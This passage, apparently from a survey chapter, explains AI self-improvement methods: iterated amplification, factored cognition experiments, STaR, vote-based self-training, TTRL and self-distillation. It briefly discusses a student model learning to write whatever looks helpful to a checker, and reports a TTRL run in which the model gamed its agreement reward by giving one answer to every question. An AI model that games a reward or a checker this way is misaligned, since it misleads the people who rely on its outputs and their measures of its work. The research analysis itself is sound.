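So the objection that errors build up is right unless something checks the answers, and even checks that take fairly little work help a lot. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* describes MAKER, a system in which language models completed over a million steps without an error by voting across independent samples. However, MAKER worked on tasks where a program could verify the result exactly.

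Voting also can't correct a mistake that every copy shares, such as a wrong figure for salt, just as averaging millions of evaluations didn't correct KataGo's mistakes. But many questions can be answered correctly without every part being exactly right. The copies would still correctly conclude that sugar is more soluble than salt if their figure for salt were off by 50 grams.

### The 2018 experiments

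Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five artificial tasks, using a fixed program in place of the person. The program could split questions and combine answers, but the model never saw the correct answers to the questions it was learning.

In one task, the model had to work out where a card ends up after someone shuffles 64 cards the same way many times. For example, the card might start in position 5 and go through 40 shuffles. The program uses the model to find the card's position after 20 shuffles, then uses it again to find where a card starting from that position ends up after 20 more. For two or three shuffles, the program doesn't need the model, because it can look up the effect of a single shuffle, and these look-ups are always correct.

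| Task | How the program splits a question | Calls to the program during training |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffles | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Value of a variable defined by other variables | Find the two variables in its definition, then combine their values | 6,000 |
| Sum over all strings that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
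| Shortest path in a network | Find the first point on the path, then the remaining distance | 24,000 |
| Label shared by a group of connected points | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

A real person's time would be expensive, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second network to predict how the program would split questions and combine answers. This network worked with the current model to produce most of the training examples. Problem size started at 8 and rose to 64, increasing whenever the model could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data.

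They compared amplification with ordinary training on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown. It needed about twice as much computation per question, because producing each training answer took several calls to both networks. But it learned how to take problems apart from at most 24,000 calls to the splitting program, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

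In the shuffling task, errors also passed from one level to the next. The model was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. At each depth, the amplified system was a little less accurate than the model was one level down, because it needed several correct answers from that level. The model still learned, apparently because accuracy at the lower levels became high enough to support the next.

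The experiments are good evidence that a model can learn from this kind of changing target without an outside score. AlphaGo Zero's training was easier in this respect because it also used the result of each game. But the 2018 tasks were very favourable to the method, because every question had a known way of splitting it that worked, and the simplest questions always got correct answers. Christiano and colleagues state that the results provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

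They also chose the training questions so that every subquestion the program might ask was reasonably common among them. In a realistic application, the designer would have to anticipate the subquestions a person might ask, because a model trained only on transit designs might be of little help with one about interest rates.

### Can people think in small pieces?

Ought, a non-profit, studied the human side of the problem. It coined the term Factored Cognition for answering hard questions through small pieces of work by people who don't know the big picture (Ought, 2018).

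*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an early experiment in which 103 programmers took turns on mathematical programming problems. Each had ten minutes before handing the notes and code to someone new. They started 40 problems and solved four. One chain of 41 people failed, probably because no one found a mistake in a single line of code in their ten minutes.

This sounds worse than it is. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one person working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Many problems ran out of players. The relay was also a chain, in which each player had to make sense of all the earlier work, rather than a tree of separate questions. One participant remembered ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read, but made good progress when the previous players had left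 a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Ought (2020) then tested trees of arguments. An expert read a film review and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed.

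There were 49 claims, 24 of them true. The judges' verdicts were right 55% of the time with no evidence, 65% with quotations alone, and 69% with subclaims and quotations. Ought chose the best rule for combining judgments separately for each condition, after seeing the results, which explains why judges with no evidence seem to do better than chance. Other rules gave between 55% and 67% for the full trees. The study doesn't show that the deeper trees were better than the shallow ones, and it only tested whether people could judge arguments, not whether they could find them.

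The mistakes are more informative than the averages. In one review, the words "kids" and "brats" made a film seem to be about high-school students. The rest of the review made clear that the characters were immature adults, but no short quotation showed this. Another review conveyed that a film was good through a whole paragraph of description, not in any single sentence. Ought suggested that larger trees might capture such things but had not tested this.

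Christiano had himself raised a harder case, in which a team has to write a good textbook on general relativity, but each helper works for only one day and has never learned calculus. Perhaps nobody can understand relativity in a day from that starting point. The team would then have to write correctly about the theory with the understanding spread across many people, none of whom understood it individually. He called this a hard problem and didn't claim to have solved it.

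*Capability amplification* uses the term "obstruction" for a limit that no amount of amplification can get past. In a simple example, a person can give the value of some random function for any string of bits, but only after hearing the string at one bit per second. If every session lasts N seconds, no team of copies can find the value for a string of N + 1 bits, no matter how many rounds they have.

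The main reply is that splitting a question doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies do only 10% better than one, their answers are still useful for training. The trained model may also learn to treat the problem as a whole instead of keeping the pieces separate. Companies and other organisations regularly do things that no member could do alone. This reply works well against the complaint that teamwork is slow, but less well against the relativity example, where the worry is that the team would never solve the problem.

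### Does the copy keep its teacher's aims?

Even if amplification produces excellent answers, a student could learn the answers without learning the aims behind them. A model trained to copy a team of personal assistants who want to help their client might learn to help the client, or it might learn to write whatever looks helpful to a checker. Both would produce the same answers on most training questions. Good average performance wouldn't rule out the second outcome, since the image classifiers discussed earlier often disagreed with their teachers even when the two were about equally accurate.

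Cotra says that both steps would have to preserve alignment, meaning that the system stays directed at what its user wants. The hope is that this is easier in small increments. If the current model is aligned, then the system made up of a well-meaning person and many copies of the model should be too, and a student that learns to imitate that system closely has little room for new behaviour.

This argument depends on the kind of training used. Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications, the amplified system would supply a reward for the student to maximise. A commenter on Cotra's summary considered imitation safe but training on such a reward unsafe. The distinction seems reasonable, because maximising a reward brings back the problem of a measure that differs from the real aim.

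In the discussion of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one reader called safe distillation the hardest part of the scheme. Another pointed to research on worst-case performance, which includes searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. The first reader replied that a model restricted in this way would probably be much less capable than an unrestricted rival, and gave only a 5% chance that developers could build an aligned version in at most twice the time. That figure is one person's guess, but the trade-off between safety and capability is real. Christiano was more optimistic. In 2017 he gave the basic strategy perhaps as much as a 50% chance of eventually working.

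Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, an AI safety research institute, made a broader objection in 2018. He thought Christiano's answers to individual problems tended to make other problems worse, and he couldn't see any concrete design that solved them all together. The 2018 experiments can't settle the dispute because each question had one correct answer, so they couldn't test whether the student would keep its aims.

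### Parts of the scheme in language models

Language models have made it much easier to try splitting questions. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes least-to-most prompting, in which a model divides a problem into subproblems and solves them in order. This is amplification without distillation. To name the capital of the country where Albert Einstein was born, the model would first find where he was born, then find the capital of Germany. It can split a difficult subproblem again in the same way.

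Christiano and colleagues expected that a sufficiently good model could eventually choose the subquestions too. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to do this. The model is instructed to list subquestions without reasoning or solutions, and a second model uses the list as a guide to answer the original question. But the second model sees the whole question, so this doesn't test whether helpers can work on part of a question without knowing what it is for.

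*SAGE-32B* (2026) describes its training as "Distillation and Amplification", but the method is closer to Hinton's. The student learns from a dataset of 5 million multi-step tasks, with a larger DeepSeek model as the teacher, and then from critiques of its own failed attempts. The teacher is stronger because it is a bigger model, so it doesn't improve when the student does.

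## Language models trained on their own selected answers

Asking a language model the same question many times and picking out the better answers is a simpler way to amplify it than splitting the question into parts. Training can then make those answers more likely, so the model needs fewer attempts next time.

The usual procedure starts with thousands of questions. For each one, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, often several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. A filter discards the attempts that look wrong, and the model trains on the rest as if a person had written them. Methods differ mainly in the filter, which may compare each answer with a known solution or only with the model's other answers.

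### Filtering with an answer key

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used questions that came with correct answers but no worked solutions. They put about ten worked examples before each question so that the model would write out its reasoning before answering. They then trained the model on the reasoning that had led to correct answers, and the improved model attempted all the questions again. Each round of training restarted from the original model to avoid overfitting, so progress carried over only through the training examples.

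Expert Iteration inspired the method, but the search that Expert Iteration used in Hex got stronger along with the network, while an answer key stays the same.

The loop stalls on questions the model never gets right, because they supply no training examples. For these, Zelikman and colleagues told the model the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. For example, in a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, the prompt marked "grocery cart" as correct. They then removed this hint from the training example, so the model had to learn to produce the same reasoning without it. They call this step rationalisation.

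The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA contains five-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K contains school word problems that take two to eight steps.

| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J trained on the answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5% | 10.7% |

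On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a GPT-3 model that had 30 times as many parameters and was trained on the answers alone. On GSM8K, the STaR model found usable reasoning for less than 29% of the training questions, and its final score was low.

The effect of repeating the loop was clearest in addition. GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right at first, and 32% after one round with rationalisation. After 16 rounds it got 89.5% of all sums right, on numbers of up to five digits, while a model trained without written working got 76.3%. When Zelikman and colleagues left out rationalisation, the model generally did badly at adding numbers of a given length until it had become good at adding numbers one digit shorter. Similarly, when a program learns a board game, its evaluations can become accurate first for positions near the end of the game and then for earlier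 ones.

The weakness of this filter is that bad reasoning can lead to a right answer. Suppose a model reasons properly on a fifth of five-choice questions and guesses on the rest. It will get 20% right by reasoning and another 16% by luck, for a total of 36%, which happens to be close to GPT-J's starting score. The filter keeps all of these correct attempts, though 44% of them are guesses. Some of the reasoning that the filter kept in the experiments merely repeated the question's description and asserted that the chosen answer fitted it.

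Sampling more randomly made this worse. In the addition task, the model's written working became meaningless and the model stopped improving. The starting model also has to be better than chance, and the older GPT-2 couldn't begin to improve even on addition.

Later methods made more use of the rejected attempts. V-STaR trains a second model, a verifier, on both correct and incorrect solutions. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), V-STaR improved accuracy on common code and mathematics tests by 4% to 17%. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists several other methods based on STaR, including Lean-STaR for formal proofs and rStar-Math, which produced strong results with small models. But a model trained this way may become overconfident. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as a baseline and describes it as often improving accuracy while greatly worsening calibration, the match between a model's confidence and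 how often it is right.

The most important successor is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer against a known solution or runs the code that the model has written. Zelikman and colleagues had pointed out how close STaR is to this. Let J be the expected number of right answers. Its slope with respect to the model's weights is

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r̂, ŷ | x) ]

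Here x is the question, y the correct answer, and r̂ and ŷ the model's reasoning and answer. The term 1(ŷ = y) equals one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, so wrong attempts add nothing to the sum, just as STaR leaves them out of its training data. Filtering is therefore roughly the same as giving a reward of one for each right answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes such rewards as central to recent advances in reasoning, and names DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 models as examples.

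### Replacing the answer key with a vote

Zelikman and colleagues suggested that a majority vote might replace known answers. Huang, Gu and colleagues tested this idea in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), using PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They had PaLM write 32 solutions to each question and kept every solution that reached the most common answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

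In one question, a family orders a $10 appetiser and four $20 main courses, then tips 20%. Two sample solutions total the food at $90 and reach $108 with the tip. A third omits the appetiser and reaches $96. The first two are kept because $108 gets the most votes.

The table shows accuracy before and after training, with PaLM reasoning step by step.

| Test | One attempt, before | Vote, before | One attempt, after | Vote, after |
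|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 56.5% | 74.4% | 73.5% | 82.1% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 70.6% | 78.2% | 76.2% | 83.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 85.2% | 88.7% | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 86.4% | 90.0% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| ANLI-A2 (inference) | 58.9% | 64.5% | 65.3% | 66.5% |
| ANLI-A3 (inference) | 60.6% | 63.4% | 67.3% | 67.9% |

After training, a single attempt by the model was about as accurate as a vote over 32 attempts had been before training, and more accurate on three of the six tests. Voting still helped the trained model, so another round of training could have improved it further, but the gain from voting over a single attempt shrank on every test. It fell from 17.9 points to 8.6 on GSM8K, and from 2.8 to 0.6 on ANLI-A3.

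A model trained on questions from all six datasets also did better on six tests with other kinds of questions. Its score on AQUA, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 35.8% to 39.0%. When PaLM wrote its own training questions, using ten real ones as examples, its GSM8K score rose to 66.2%, about 7 points less than with real questions.

Huang and colleagues chose the training examples without using any correct answers, although people had written the worked examples in the prompts. Their method relied on agreement between solutions being a decent guide to correctness. On the GSM8K training questions, the more solutions agreed on an answer, the more likely it was to be right. When a wrong answer won the vote, usually few solutions had reached it, so it added few examples to the training data.

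### When the vote picks the wrong answer

A vote can be reliable even if most individual attempts are wrong. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.4, and six wrong answers have 0.1 each. Over 64 attempts, the right answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong one about 6.

To bound the chance that a particular wrong answer ties or beats the right one, we start with the number 1, double it for every vote for that wrong answer, and halve it for every vote for the right one. The number's average value is 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 after one attempt, and 0.9ⁿ after n independent attempts. If the wrong answer has at least as many votes as the right one, the number is at least 1, and because its average is 0.9ⁿ, the probability of this is at most 0.9ⁿ. For 64 attempts that is about 0.12%, or 0.7% for all six wrong answers together. The vote is therefore right more than 99% of the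 time, compared with 40% for a single attempt.

Now suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and one wrong answer has 0.5. This could happen if a question often leads the model to make the same mistake. Over 64 attempts, the wrong answer wins the vote about 96% of the time and the right one about 3%. A single attempt is right ten times as often as the vote, and adding more attempts makes the vote even more likely to be wrong.

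Training on the winning answer then makes that answer even more likely. The table assumes that each round doubles the odds of the winning answer and that the probabilities of the other answers fall in proportion.

| Round | First question: right answer | Second question: right answer | Second question: popular wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
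| 2 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.89 |

After three rounds the model is about equally confident on both questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure, in which a popular wrong answer wins a larger share of the vote each round. It proposes checking answers with an outside tool before rewarding them.

A vote also discards information about how strongly the answers agreed, so an answer that gets 95% of the votes and one that wins with 30% become the same kind of label. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that on complex problems the most frequent answer may reflect a systematic bias. Voting is also hard to apply to essays or advice because, as *Semantic Voting* (2025) notes, it needs answers that match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

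### Can the model skip the reasoning?

Huang and colleagues mainly trained PaLM to reason better, so it still wrote out its steps. Amortisation could go further if the model learned to give the final answer immediately. Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. The title uses psychologists' terms for fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2).

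One method has a language model answer unlabeled questions using a slow procedure with intermediate steps. Where a task has a single correct answer, the method runs the procedure several times on each question and keeps the final answer only if enough of the results agree. It then discards the steps and trains the model to give the final answer directly.

Three of the four procedures they tried worked at least partly:

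- **Rephrase and Respond** has the model restate a question more clearly before answering it.
- **System 2 Attention** has it rewrite the prompt without irrelevant or biasing material, such as the user's own opinion.
- **Branch-Solve-Merge** splits an evaluation into separate criteria, judges each one and combines the verdicts.

After training, the distilled models did better than they had when answering directly before it. They used much less computation than the slow procedure and sometimes did better than it. But The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models* reported that the method failed for chain-of-thought reasoning, the ordinary step-by-step working that models use for mathematics.

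Huang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They trained PaLM on direct answers as well as reasoning, and also tested how well it answered without written steps.

| Test | Direct answer, before | Direct answer, after | Step-by-step vote, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 17.9% | 32.2% | 74.4% |
| DROP | 60.0% | 71.7% | 78.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 84.4% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| ANLI-A3 | 55.8% | 66.9% | 63.4% |

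After training, PaLM's direct answers on OpenBookQA and ANLI-A3 were more accurate than the vote used to train it. On GSM8K, they closed only a quarter of the gap between its original direct answers and the vote. Its direct answers improved more when the training data also included reasoning. When trained on direct answers alone, it scored only 23.6% on GSM8K.

A likely reason for the difference is that a word problem needs several calculations, each using the previous result. When the model writes out the steps, it runs its network again for each new token and can use the intermediate results. To answer directly, it has to do all the calculations in very few passes. A child can memorise 7 × 8 because it keeps coming up, but the next word problem will probably have different numbers.

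More recent work has had more success at shortening reasoning than at removing it. *CAC-CoT* (2025) trained a model on compact reasoning and reports that the model wrote about a third as much as comparable models without losing accuracy. This evidence comes largely from a set of easy questions that hardly require reasoning, so we can't infer from it how much reasoning can be shortened on hard problems.

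### The vote as a reward

Huang and colleagues' main experiments collected one batch of answers and trained on it. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead took a new vote at every training step. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the questions from the test it will be evaluated on, without the correct answers.

For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and the most common answer becomes the label. Training then uses 32 of the solutions, with a reward of one for those that match the label and zero for the rest. The algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the others for the same question:

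advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 12 of the 32 solutions match, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The 12 get an advantage of about +1.3 and become more likely, while the other 20 get about −0.8 and become less likely. GRPO therefore trains the model against wrong attempts, which were only left out of training in STaR. If all 32 match, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

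The table gives the average accuracy of single attempts before and after training. AIME 2024 and AMC contain competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 is somewhat easier, and GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
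| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Zuo and colleagues also found that the trained model's single attempts scored higher than the original model's vote, in one case by more than 20 points. Training on one test improved results on others. On MATH-500, the gains were close to those from training on the same questions with the correct answers.

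Some of this improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions right and 36.3% of the medium ones. Its answers to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, out of a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right. A model that does worse on easy questions than on harder ones may be rambling or failing to state its answer clearly, and a vote can easily correct that. Accuracy on the hardest questions rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

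Still, the gains on AIME are puzzling, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote was initially right on only 37% of the questions. Zuo and colleagues explain this as a "lucky hit". If the correct answer is 5, the vote picks 7, and one attempt gives 9, that attempt correctly gets a reward of zero even though the label is wrong. The original model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of all attempts, and 92% of the rewards were correct.

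Most rewards can be correct even when training reinforces a wrong answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 5%, the winning wrong answer has 15%, and the rest is scattered among other wrong answers. Training then encourages only the attempts that gave the winning wrong answer, and it discourages the ones that gave the right answer. Yet 80% of the rewards are correct, because the scattered answers are rightly marked wrong. These lucky hits can limit the damage from a wrong label, but they can't teach the model the right answer to that question. The gains must come from questions where the vote was right, or from habits that help whatever the label is. He and colleagues found some support for the second possibility, since training on incorrect majority votes could still improve a model's reasoning.

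The benefit of training on votes also depends on what it is compared with. *Learning on the Job* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on tasks selected for their relevance to the test. On most tests, this worked better than training on votes. Training on the selected tasks first and then on votes gave the best results on all the mathematics tests.

### What happens when training continues

TTRL's runs were short and used small tests, so they didn't show whether a model could keep improving this way. Zuo and colleagues suggested that the method could make unbounded lifelong learning possible. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the same method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer and with larger datasets.

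At first, training on answers chosen by vote worked about as well as training on the real answers, and at its best it roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new competition problems. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while training on the real answers kept improving the model beyond that point. Accuracy also collapsed on an easier set of 12,000 problems after more than two passes through the data.

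The reward rose sharply when accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This strategy earns the highest possible reward because the rule rewards agreement among the model's answers. A model that tries to solve each problem gets an average reward of 0.7 if 70% of its attempts agree, while a model that answers every question with "1" gets a reward of 1.

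Shafayat and colleagues saw no such collapse on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. They think the model quickly settles on one answer to each question, after which all its attempts agree and the advantages are zero. A large dataset keeps supplying new questions on which the attempts still disagree, so training constantly pushes the model towards a shortcut that works for all of them.

He et al. confirmed this on a wider range of methods. Besides voting, they tested rewards based on the model's confidence, such as how much probability it gives to the tokens it writes. Every method that relied only on the model's own signals improved it at first and then made it worse. When the decline began depended more on the starting model than on adjustments to the method. They argue that all these methods sharpen the model's existing preferences, which helps only as long as its confident answers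 tend to be correct. Zuo also co-led this study, so its more cautious conclusion comes partly from the researchers who introduced TTRL.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest is to stop training when performance peaks. This requires some real answers, but a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO was enough to find the peak, which came at about the same step on every test.

They also took all the votes from the original model before training and kept the resulting labels fixed. Because the labels no longer changed with the model, it couldn't earn a reward by giving the same answer to everything. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy, so updating the votes had little benefit, at least in this experiment. This is some evidence against Zuo and colleagues' account, which attributes TTRL's success partly to the votes improving along with the model.

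The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. The model could then go through the data three times without collapsing, and it did about as well as when it was trained on the full set with real answers. The researchers could pick out the easy problems without knowing any answers, by measuring how strongly the model's attempts at each problem agreed with one another.

More recent proposals keep the vote but use it more selectively. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the leading answer's share of the attempts on each problem during training, and how often the leader has changed recently, to allow intervention before the right answer disappears. *SelectTTRL* (2026) leaves TTRL's rule unchanged and chooses which questions to train on. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li,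 Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the winning solution to guide the model token by token, and skips any question on which fewer than half the attempts agree.

### Training on unfiltered output

Models can also get worse from one generation to the next when each trains on a large collection of texts written by the previous one, with no filter or reward. Researchers call this decline model collapse. Shafayat and colleagues treat it as well established, citing Shumailov and colleagues and Alemohammad and colleagues (both 2024), among others.

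Rare answers disappear first. If an answer has a probability of 1% and the next model learns from 100 samples, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. A model that only reproduces its training data will then never give that answer, and neither will its successors. The lost probability shifts to more common answers, so the output becomes less varied even though nobody has selected for agreement.

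Errors also add up from one model to the next. Suppose a simple model learns the average of a quantity whose standard deviation is 1. Its estimate from n real measurements has a variance of 1/n. It then generates n artificial measurements centred on that estimate. The next model learns only from those, so it inherits the first error and adds a new one with the same variance. After k generations the variance is k/n, which grows without limit.

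The result is very different if every generation keeps all the earlier data, including the real measurements. In generation k, the new batch makes up only 1/k of the data, so its random error moves the estimate by only 1/k as much. The variance is then

(1/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations follow. With n = 100, the typical error starts at 0.10. After 50 generations it is 0.71 if each batch replaces the last, but only 0.13 if the data accumulate. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) proposed accumulating real and synthetic data in this way. The calculation assumes that the model has the right form and learns without systematic mistakes. Even then, keeping the old data only stops the error from growing without limit, and the estimate never becomes better than it was in the first generation.

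A verifier can improve the model as well as keep it stable. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers but also 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 36 right and 18 wrong, so two thirds of the new training data are right. The odds of a right answer have tripled, because the verifier is three times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. If each new model reproduces its training data exactly, the same verifier will raise the share to 86% in the second round and 95% in the third.

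This works only if the checker's mistakes are random. If the checker always accepts one particular wrong answer, that answer will be selected in every round and may eventually replace the right one. A majority vote has this problem whenever the model's most common answer is wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues caution that results from training directly on generated text may not carry over to reinforcement learning. But He and colleagues found early signs that a better check on answers helps in reinforcement learning too. They tested rewards for problems where checking an answer is easier than finding it. The model kept improving with these rewards, whereas it collapsed when the reward came only from its confidence or the agreement among its own answers.

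## One language model as both teacher and student

STaR and its successors score each attempt only as a whole. If a fifty-line solution fails because of line 12, the score doesn't show which line to change. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token. The student writes an attempt, and a teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at each position. The teacher was originally a separate, usually larger model. In 2026 several groups used the student itself as the teacher, with a worked solution added to the teacher's prompt.

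### Correcting the student's own attempts

A student trained only on a teacher's text has no examples of what to do after a mistake the teacher wouldn't make. If the teacher never drops a minus sign, for instance, its solutions won't show how to continue after dropping one. When the student drops one, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely.

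The number of errors can therefore grow faster than the length of the text. Suppose a student has a 0.001 probability of going wrong at each token of a 100-token answer. If it recovers at once, it writes 0.1 bad tokens on average. If every token after the first error is also bad, it writes about 5. Doubling the answer's length doubles the first figure and nearly quadruples the second. Song and Zheng trace this argument to Ross and colleagues (2011), who studied learners that imitate an expert. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps. Asking the expert about situations the learner reaches can reduce this growth, provided the expert knows how to recover from them.

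Agarwal and colleagues (2024) applied this idea in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. The student first writes an answer. The teacher then processes the answer and, at every position, gives its probabilities for the next token given the student's preceding tokens. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher needs only one pass over the finished text because it doesn't generate any itself. Each token gets its own correction, whereas GRPO gives all the tokens of an answer the same reward.

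*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) reports that Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on summarisation, translation, arithmetic and general instruction-following. Google later used a version of it for Gemma 2, and Alibaba used it for the smaller Qwen3 models. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab repeated Qwen3's approach with a fraction of the computation that reinforcement learning takes.

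### Forward and reverse KL

Researchers call the KL measured from the teacher's side forward, and the one measured from the student's side reverse. With q for the teacher and p for the student,

forward KL = Σ q(a) log(q(a)/p(a))

reverse KL = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

Suppose a teacher solving a quadratic equation gives a probability of 0.49 to factorising, 0.49 to using the formula, and 0.02 to dividing both sides by something that might be zero. Neither student in the table matches these probabilities.

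| | Factorise | Formula | Divide | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.46 bits | 0.98 bits |
| Student B | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.79 bits | 0.84 bits |

Forward KL favours student A, which blunders a third of the time but still uses both good methods, while reverse KL favours student B, which rarely blunders but almost never uses the formula. Student B seems better for solving problems, since one good method is enough.

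Reverse KL is also easy to estimate from the student's own text. Each token the student writes gets a reward of log(q/p), which requires only the teacher's probability q and the student's probability p for that token. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the reward is about −1.6 in natural logarithms. Averaged over the student's choices, this reward equals minus the reverse KL.

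But a negative reward doesn't show what the student should have written. Song and Zheng explain that it raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the student's current probabilities. If the right token has a probability of 0.001 and a second wrong token has 0.499, the wrong token's score rises 499 times as much. Comparing the teacher's and student's full distributions avoids this but takes more memory.

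The direction of the KL divergence and the source of the training text can be chosen separately. Agarwal and colleagues varied both, and also trained on mixtures of the student's outputs and fixed texts.

### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

A teacher can score higher than its student and still fail to improve it. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) identify two conditions for successful distillation on competition mathematics: the teacher should reason similarly to the student, and it should be able to do something the student hasn't already learned.

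To test the first condition, they compared two larger models as teachers for a small Qwen3 base model. The teachers had broadly similar scores, but one was an ordinary Qwen3 model and the other was a base model trained with GRPO. The GRPO teacher worked better. Its most likely tokens overlapped more with the student's at the start, and its students stayed ahead even after the overlaps had become similar. The teachers may have differed in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive on its own.

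For the second condition, a student with 1.5 billion parameters learned little from a 7-billion-parameter teacher that had gone through the same training. It learned much more once the teacher had been trained further with reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues reversed the process by taking a model improved with reinforcement learning and using its earlier version as the teacher. The student lost all its gains from reinforcement learning. A larger teacher from the same family brought the student down to the same level, even though that teacher had scored slightly higher than the student. The loss doesn't measure whether an answer is right, so distillation can replace good behavior with worse behavior.

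The teacher's feedback became less reliable further into a long answer. When a pairing of teacher and student failed, first giving the student ordinary training on the teacher's text could make it work, because this brought the two models' choices closer together.

### Putting the solution in the teacher's prompt

In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), an early paper on self-distillation for language models, Snell, Klein and Zhong gave a model extra context, such as instructions or worked examples, and recorded its answers. They then trained the same model to give those answers without the context. This method, called context distillation, can save a developer from repeating long instructions in every prompt. However, the student learns from answers the model gave with the context, so it gets no feedback on its own mistakes.

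*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combined this idea with on-policy distillation in a method called On-Policy Self-Distillation, or OPSD. In one example prompt, the student has to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher gets the same problem and a reference solution, which finds the derivative 6x + 2 and evaluates it as 14. Although the prompt then tells the teacher to solve the problem in its own way, the teacher doesn't write an answer. Instead, OPSD places the student's attempt after the teacher's prompt, and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token in the attempt.

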